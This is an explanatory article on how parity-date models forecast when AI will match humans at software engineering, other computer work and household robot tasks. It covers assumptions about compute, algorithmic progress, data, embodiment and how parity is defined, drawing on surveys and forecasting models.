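# Modelling When AI Will Match Humans: How Compute, Data and Embodiment Assumptions Set the Forecast Dates

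## What a parity-date model is

A parity-date model calculates the year in which artificial intelligence (AI) matches people at some kind of work, based on assumptions about the inputs to AI, above all computing power. That year, called the parity date, is meaningful only for a specified kind of work and a specified test, because the same AI system can beat people at one job and do very badly at another. Software engineering, other professional work done at a computer, and household manipulation by robots make good test cases because they draw on the inputs so differently. A computer can run a program and check much of it in seconds, but nobody can grade a legal memo by running it, even though it is also written on a computer. Household tasks such as folding laundry require a robot with hands.

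### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOPs, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on a well-known AI forecast from the same year. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^23 to 10^26 is three orders of magnitude.

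Modellers build on compute partly for convenience. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in its guide to the same forecast that people can count operations, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit. A better reason is that many of the designs behind modern AI had existed for decades but only began to work well once researchers could afford to run them at scale.

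Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast relied mainly on a study from the same year by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. The newest needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP on algorithms ten times as efficient as the base year's counts as 10^26.

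Modellers are willing to extrapolate from compute because of scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. These are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same proportion. But they typically predict the error in guessing the next word of a text, and no scaling law gives the error at which a model can do an accountant's job. The modeller therefore has to assume a compute requirement, the effective compute at which AI reaches parity in a kind of work, and this is usually the least certain number in the forecasting model.

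More compute does not directly supply data or robots. Developers who run short of data recorded from people or the physical world can use synthetic data, which models or simulators produce. Embodiment, the need to act through a physical body, requires data from robots, good enough hardware, reliability, and factories to build the machines. Published models tend to treat these limits in little detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI comes to automate its own development, has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, leaves data constraints to a possible extension.

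### The simplest model

Given a requirement and a growth rate, finding the date is, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, "a matter of simple division":

years to parity = (orders of magnitude between today's effective compute and the requirement) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

Effective compute reaches the requirement R in T = log10(R / E) / log10(c × a) years, where E is today's effective compute, c is the yearly growth factor of training compute and a is the yearly improvement factor from algorithms.

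Suppose that matching humans at software engineering requires 3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than is available today, that training compute quadruples each year, and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. At that rate, reaching the requirement takes 3 / 1.08 = 2.8 years. Counting from October 2026, the parity date falls in the summer of 2029.

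These inputs are illustrative. The gap of 3 isn't based on a measurement, and the growth rates are round numbers, though they are close to published estimates. Astral Codex Ten reproduces Epoch AI figures in which compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0, for a combined factor of 10.7 (the separate factors are rounded). At that rate, the same gap takes 2.9 years to close.

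Sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's output moves when its assumptions change. Here, changing one input at a time is enough. Raising the gap from 3 to 5 orders of magnitude lengthens the wait from 2.8 years to 4.6, so at this pace a modeller who gets the requirement wrong by a factor of ten is out by only about eleven months. A smaller error in a growth rate can have a larger effect. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3, the wait for the original gap rises to 4.2 years, and the same error adds more years when the gap is larger. Even this toy version shows a modeller which inputs to estimate most carefully.

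The same division works on any quantity that grows at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project applies it to revenue. Frontier AI companies were earning roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025, and that figure was growing about 4.1 times a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. Revenue of $100 trillion, on the scale of the whole world economy, is 3.7 orders of magnitude higher, so at that rate the companies would reach it around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but cautions that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows how much revenue would count as human-level AI. Compute models have the same two problems, because growth in compute may slow and the modeller has to choose the threshold.

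The formula also includes only compute and algorithms. Suppose a household robot needs the same 2.8 years of growth in effective compute, but collecting enough robot data and building reliable hands takes 8 years (again an invented figure). Parity then arrives in 8 years, and doubling the world's supply of chips would not bring it forward. The binding constraint is the input that takes longest, here the data and the hands.

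### Scenarios, distributions and judgements

The 2.8-year answer is a scenario, which means it follows one set of assumptions through to the end. Scenarios can be much more detailed than this calculation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), for example, narrates several years of AI development. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that working out a specific path is valuable even when that path is unlikely. The overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when the writing began, but putting a date in a scenario does not make that date probable. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate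 dramatically as AI speeds up AI research. Each of these scenarios would put different numbers into the formula.

To get a probability distribution over dates, modellers can run a Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each fixed input with a range, draw a random value from every range, compute the date, and repeat this thousands of times. Half of the resulting dates fall before the median, and a tenth fall before the 10th percentile. In the worked example, if the growth rates stay fixed and the gap is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, the median is still 2.8 years, but the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.3 and 4.3 years. Varying the growth rates as well would stretch the late end most, because the gap is divided by the growth rate, so a rate below the central value adds more years than a rate equally far above it removes.

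In its review of AI timeline models, Epoch AI describes a forecast for whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The modeller drew separate dates for sufficient hardware, funding, brain scanning resolution and neuroscience, and took the latest of the four in each run. That gave a 10th percentile of 2047, a median of 2064 and a 90th percentile beyond 2100. He drew the four dates independently, although better scanners would presumably also speed up neuroscience. Treating linked ingredients as independent tends to make the latest date too late. A distribution therefore adds assumptions to those in the formula, and its input ranges may be only one person's opinion.

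A judgemental forecast is a date, or a set of probabilities, that a person or group gives without an explicit model. The forecaster may well have looked at several models first. It would be natural to expect the explicit models to agree better with each other than people's opinions do, but Epoch AI found the reverse when it compared forecasts from around 2022. The judgemental medians ran from 2039 to 2060. The medians from explicit models ran from 2052 to past the year 3000, depending on whether the modeller extrapolated compute or reasoned from how rarely big breakthroughs happen. (The forecasts did not all define the event in the same way, which accounts for some of the spread.)

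In practice, forecasters combine model output with judgement, and it helps to know which parts of a forecast came from each. When Lifland ran the AI Futures Model with his own parameter values, the median was late 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that he then moved his published median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it does not represent, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments were judgement, but the model's own output also rests partly on judgement, since the group acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters' views can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028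 in about three months.

The date from any parity-date model is conditional on an assumed gap between AI and humans and on growth continuing at an assumed rate. Epoch AI's documentation for GATE describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that do not represent Epoch AI's own view of the future. A model can get most of its structure right and still give a date that is far off. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave a median date of about 2050 for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* had warned that the numerical estimates were still very much in flux. The estimate that contributed most to the error was algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and which Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's later data, puts at 200%.

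### Where the models came from

Forecasting machine intelligence from hardware trends goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled up by the size of the brain to get about 10^14 operations a second. His estimate of the compute required had grown a hundredfold since the early 1970s, but Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, still forecast about 2030, much as he had in the mid-1980s, because the price of computing had started to fall faster. He was forecasting robots but counted only the computation, not the body. Ray Kurzweil used the same approach in about 2000 and forecast the late 2020s. Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-like model, and added algorithmic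 progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, and later GATE, kept that kind of requirement and added AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development work that AI itself does, which can speed up further progress. The AI Futures Model bases its requirement on a benchmark trend in AI time horizons instead of on the brain. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate (usually 50% or 80%). According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the model used time horizons to set the effective compute required for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff.

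Anyone building a parity-date model must first define parity, because the definition alone can move the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The modeller then projects compute and algorithms, and sets a requirement for each kind of work. Next, the modeller adds the feedback from AI R&D automation, which accelerates growth, and the limits from data and embodiment, which can delay a date however much compute there is. Combining these gives a date for each kind of work, which the modeller tests by varying the assumptions and checking earlier forecasts against what happened.

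## Deciding what counts as parity in each kind of work

A definition of parity has to specify the tasks, the people and the conditions of the comparison. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about the date if they choose these differently.

### Every task or every occupation

The two survey medians that the AI Futures Project cites, 69 years apart, come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of two questions that sound nearly the same. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other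 was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The pooled answers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047. For every occupation, the chance reached 50% only in 2116. This is strange, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupations question came after several others about particular jobs. One of these asked for an occupation that would be among the last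 to become automatable. Having just thought of a hard case, respondents may have pushed back the date for all jobs. (The most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, the category that includes software engineering.)

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

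| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it is still longer than most careers. The latest answers also call for some caution because, according to Portfolio, only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and the sample probably has too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published.

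Even the format of the answer affects forecasts of the same event. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years. On the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

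Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey answers and recommends a single estimate that combines tasks and occupations. Combining them, and using a median where AI Impacts used a mean, gives a 50% date of 2073. The combined estimate corrects an imbalance, since he found that people quote the tasks date far more often than the occupations date. It is less useful to a modeller, who cannot set a compute requirement for the average of two definitions.

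Dates for single tasks are easier to interpret. AI Impacts asked about 39 of them in 2023, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. Respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a website that takes payments, from scratch and without further human input, by 2028, and that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee by 2033. Only six tasks had later dates. One was wiring a new house, but the other five were cognitive, so respondents did not simply expect physical tasks to come last. VentureBeat lists 22 years, or about 2045, for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years, or about 2050, for solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

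Respondents also expected a long gap between automating a task and automating the job it belongs to. They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (adapt an existing model with extra training) by 2028. But they expected the whole job of an AI researcher to be automated later than 2047, their date for AI being able to do every task. Anyone who uses such a survey to check a model of software engineering would get very different answers from the website task and from the whole occupation.

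### The people, the success rate and the price

The AI Impacts wording compares machines with "human workers" without specifying which ones. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) set a much stricter standard. The AI must pass for human in conversation while judges try in good faith to unmask it, and the human it competes with is in the top 5% and can consult experts.

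The choice between requiring "every task" and "90% of tasks" can matter as much as the choice of which human to compare AI with. Suppose a job has ten tasks of equal weight, and AI matches humans at nine of them by 2035 and at the last in 2060 (invented dates). The parity date is 2035 under the 90% rule but 2060 under the "every task" rule, because that rule makes the forecast depend entirely on the hardest task.

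A definition of parity also needs a success rate, which many forecasts leave out. AI time horizons, for example, are shorter at 80% success than at 50%. For physical work, even 80% would be far too low. A household robot that attempts 20 chores a day and succeeds at 95% of them fails about once a day, which is a lot if it breaks dishes when it fails. At 99.9%, it fails about once in 50 days. Going from 95% to 99.9% might take years of engineering, and a video of one successful attempt doesn't show which rate a robot has reached.

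A definition of parity also needs to specify what help the AI and the human may each use. A system that asks an engineer for advice, or a robot that hands difficult moments to a remote operator, may be useful long before it can work alone, but definitions with the word "unaided" exclude both. The human's tools matter too, because a lawyer with a research database and a lawyer without one set different standards for the AI to meet.

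A stricter cost requirement can delay the forecast date for parity by a few years. AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts, allows an AI to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. If the cost of running an AI of a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), a system that cost five times as much as human labour would take another 2.3 years to cost the same.

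Finally, a forecaster has to choose between a result in a laboratory and use in the world. The AI Impacts task dates are close to the first, since a leading lab only has to be able to build the system within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for a commercially available product, and widespread use is a further step. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability. This is a good reason not to read a capability date as the date when jobs disappear, though it doesn't make the capability date wrong.

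When a definition leaves these choices open, people can disagree about whether the date has already passed. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% thought that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but disagreement is unsurprising when the definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks is or how to test performance on it.

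A precise definition does not produce agreement either. There is little room to argue about what counts as solving a Millennium Prize problem, yet in a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. A demanding definition can also go with an early date. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, personally expects AI to equal or beat the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. He expects AI to replace physical labour later, because companies would first have to build better robots and then manufacture billions of them.

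### With and without physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves physical work out of its definition altogether. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, within the fivefold cost limit. The human standard is performance in 2025. (A footnote to the same post instead gives the standard as "top human performance", which is harder to beat.)

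In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which matters when comparing them with others. An even chance by 2050 on that assumption is only a 40% chance overall, because the chance of AGI arriving this century is put at 80%. By 2065 the overall chance is 60%. A rough interpolation between the two dates has it passing 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

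Removing physical work from a definition should bring the date forward, all else equal, because the AI has less to do. Yet 2050 is later than the 2042 date that AI Impacts got for all tasks, including physical ones. The two forecasts had different respondents, human standards and cost limits, and were made in different years, so we can't isolate the effect of robotics by comparing them.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, offers a somewhat better comparison because it runs two AGI questions. The "weakly general" question involves only software. Its criteria include passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award, and reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. The "first general AI" question has a tougher Turing test, which lasts two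 hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who try to expose the machine. It also has a robotics test in which the system, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, must satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent.

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general one, each from roughly 1,800 or more forecasters. The stricter criteria add about four years. The robotics requirement presumably accounts for some of that gap, and the harder conversation test could account for some too.

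80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by an organisation that gives career advice, criticises the stricter definition as both too demanding and not demanding enough. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model-car requirement could delay the date until after AI can do remote jobs or help with scientific research. But the criteria don't test long projects or original insight, so a system might meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both objections seem right and count against using either Metaculus date as a parity date for a particular kind of work. Assembling a model car would also be weak evidence that a robot could clear up a stranger's kitchen.

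Forecasts under this definition have become much earlier. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026, the Metaculus median was a 50% chance by 2032. Some of the shift may reflect who was answering, since the two figures come from different people and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters unusually interested in AI.

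### Working definitions

Software engineering, other computer work and household manipulation need different tests, but the tests can share most of their settings. Each test compares the AI with the median person who does the work for a living, since that is who an employer would otherwise hire. The AI gets the same instructions and tools as the human and no other human help, and it must not cost more than the human. It has to succeed at least as often as the person does, rather than at a fixed rate, because people fail too. The parity date is when independent testers first record this result, even if nobody uses the system at work yet.

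For software engineering, testers draw a random sample of real assignments from working codebases, ranging from one-hour bug fixes to projects that take a skilled engineer a month, and group them by length. AI reaches parity when, in every group, reviewers who do not know who wrote the code accept its work at least as often as the median engineer's. Scoring the groups separately prevents success on easy fixes from hiding failure on long projects. This standard is lower than the one for the Automated Coder, which also has to replace a company's best engineers.

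For other professional work at a computer, testers sample assignments from each occupation, such as a legal memo or a set of accounts. Experienced practitioners then compare the AI's work with the median professional's without knowing which is which. AI reaches parity when, in 90% of the occupations, they rate its work at least as good in at least half of the comparisons and find no more serious errors in it than in the professional's. The threshold is below 100% so that one occupation where AI lags can't delay the parity date by itself. Separate assignments don't test some parts of a job, such as looking after a client for several years, so AI could reach parity on this test before it could do the whole job.

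For household manipulation, a robot spends a day in each of 50 homes it has never entered. It folds laundry, clears the table, loads the dishwasher, changes the beds and tidies up. Parity means that, without a remote operator, it completes at least as many of these chores as the median paid housekeeper would in the same day and breaks no more. The cost limit includes repairs and the purchase price, spread over the robot's working life. A few dozen robots would be enough to pass this test, so robots would do most of the world's housework only at a later date, which would depend on how quickly factories could build them.

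## Projecting compute and algorithmic progress

After choosing a test for each kind of work, the modeller can project how fast effective compute will grow. Training compute is easier to project than algorithmic progress because chips and power plants have to be ordered years ahead. Even so, published growth rates for compute range from about 2.5x to 5x a year, largely because they measure different things.

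### What goes into a training run

The compute in one training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = (yearly spending on computing) × (operations per dollar) × (share of the chips given to the run) × (length of the run in years)

If a developer spends $10 billion a year and gets 5 × 10^17 operations per dollar (illustrative figures), a run that occupies a fifth of its chips for six months uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Doubling the spending, the operations per dollar, the share of chips or the duration doubles the run's compute, but some of these have much less room to grow than others.

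Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The cost of a training run has risen 3.5x a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49x a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2x, which is close to the estimated growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods.

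The 3.5x includes the effect of longer training runs. According to Epoch AI, the time that frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish ahead. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaces the growth in duration, growth in training compute will then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

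The share of a developer's chips that goes to its largest training run also has a ceiling. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a developer's research and training compute, and experiments take the rest. Such a developer could make its largest run ten times bigger by stopping all its experiments. It could do this only once, gaining the equivalent of about 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year, and it would lose the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

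The remaining factors are spending and chips. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at 1.49x a year, training compute would take 17 years to grow 1,000-fold. Any projection of much faster growth depends mainly on how much money developers will spend.

### What outsiders know about 2026

The figure of 5x a year is less current than it looks. The largest training run of known size is still that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. A modeller who applies 5x to 2026 is therefore extrapolating, even for the months that have already passed.

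This makes it hard to explain why a new model is better. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. That counts against Todd's explanation for the trend as a whole, but it does not provide a figure that other modellers can use.

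Outsiders know more about companies' total computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), which is growth of roughly 4x a year. These totals cover experiments and serving customers as well as training.

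OpenAI managed this partly by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. The global stock only tripled in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of it by the end of that year. If two companies start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry, which has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, new capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. The same data show signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may just be a lull between chip generations.

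### Power, memory and money

AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already had to plan most of the largest sites that will open before late 2028, which gives modellers some evidence about the near future. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. The current record is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the record will have grown only about 2.2x a year from its current level. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so growth in training compute wouldn't necessarily slow as much.

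Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply in 2026. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) reports analysts' estimates that supply will still meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). It has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). SK Hynix has an interest in predicting scarcity because it sells memory, but customers who sign contracts that far ahead evidently expect it too.

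A memory shortage also weakens the link between money and compute. Kim, in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, reports the brokerage's estimate that the largest cloud companies plan to invest $1.3 trillion in AI infrastructure in 2027, up 60%. KB Securities expects memory's share of AI infrastructure investment to rise from 40% to 57% over the same year. If both figures are right and cover the same spending, the money left for everything except memory grows by only about 15%. KB Securities was recommending memory makers' shares at the time, so its numbers may be too high. But a modeller who multiplies 60% more spending by the usual improvement in chips could badly overestimate how much compute the money buys. The modeller could later make the opposite error if the industry ends up with too much capacity, a risk Howell (2026) raises in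 *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

The limit on capital is the hardest to estimate, because investors can change their minds. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth depends increasingly on savings, lenders and shareholders. In its May analysis, Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, keeping up 4x growth would require AI investment to more than double every year. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. *Trends in AI* reports that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. The May analysis is more convincing for the years after about 2028,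 because it addresses where the money would have to come from.

### Turning limits into a path

Some modellers calculate the slowdown in compute growth within the model itself. In *GATE*, a simulated planner chooses how much to invest, adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive, and energy limits restrict total compute. If AI starts to enlarge the economy, more money is available to invest and compute grows faster again. The projected path therefore depends on many economic assumptions that are hard to check.

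A simpler method is to set a growth rate for each year, as Thomas Kwa does in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note whose full model is about AI speeding up its own development. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029. The growth factor then falls linearly from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. Kwa describes the early rate as consistent with Epoch AI's estimates and the later rates as an approximation of the series in the AI Futures Model. His 2.6x is close to the growth of new chip capacity worldwide and well below the growth of compute used in training runs, which makes sense if runs can't keep getting longer or taking a larger share of the chips.

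From January 2027 to the end of 2029, compute grows about 18-fold at Kwa's rate of 2.6x a year and 125-fold at 5x a year, Epoch AI's historical rate for training runs. Without algorithmic progress, a 1,000-fold increase would take until spring 2031 at a steady 5x and until early 2036 on Kwa's path.

A compute path like Kwa's is a judgement about when several limits will begin to slow growth, and it doesn't identify which limit will do so first. Kwa draws his other main parameters from ranges but uses the same compute series in every simulation. A modeller who wants the forecast's tails to reflect uncertainty about compute should also vary the year in which the slowdown begins.

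### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold gain for image recognition this way. The method works only for tasks the older model could already do. The paper notes that for abilities older algorithms could hardly have produced at all, the same comparison gives astronomical savings. The figure of 44 may therefore be a large underestimate of algorithmic progress.

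Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted formulas to the records of hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by about 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Many forecasting models base their central estimate on this figure, but the data end before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI separately estimates that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer requires more computation. It also finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before, though other changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, happened at about the same time.

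Another method treats algorithmic progress as whatever growth in ability compute doesn't explain. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to time horizons and get 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.9x to 37x. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate was about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Kwa's model starts at 5x a year, and he describes its parameters as basically educated guesses.

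The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match something a leading model can already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI, puts it at 16x to 60x a year. Catching up should be faster than leading, since followers can copy known methods and train on the leader's output. To forecast a parity date, the modeller needs the rate at the frontier, because no model has yet passed the test and so there is none to catch up with. Using the 60x figure in a parity-date formula would therefore be a mistake even if it were measured perfectly.

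### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly multiplier assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements since 2012. Together, the improvements they tested cut the required compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so they partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

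They then compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes. The LSTM was the standard language network of the early 2010s, and the transformer replaced it and underlies today's models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at a lenient error threshold to 29x at a stricter one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360x from all the improvements, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes that help more in larger runs: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

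That extrapolation is long because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope makes a big difference at 2023 budgets. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of scale effect in their historical data and judged it negligible, but better algorithms and bigger runs arrived together in those data, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiments can separate them, but they are still better evidence that the scale effect exists than of its exact size.

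If the effect is real, the measured rate of progress depends on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design, a mixture of experts. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x because no new algorithm is introduced.

For the modeller, the danger is double counting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the problem with two formulas. The usual one is

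capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A, the quality of the algorithms, is whatever is needed to make the equation balance. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If good algorithms are waiting for bigger runs, A is larger than T and capability grows with the square of compute.

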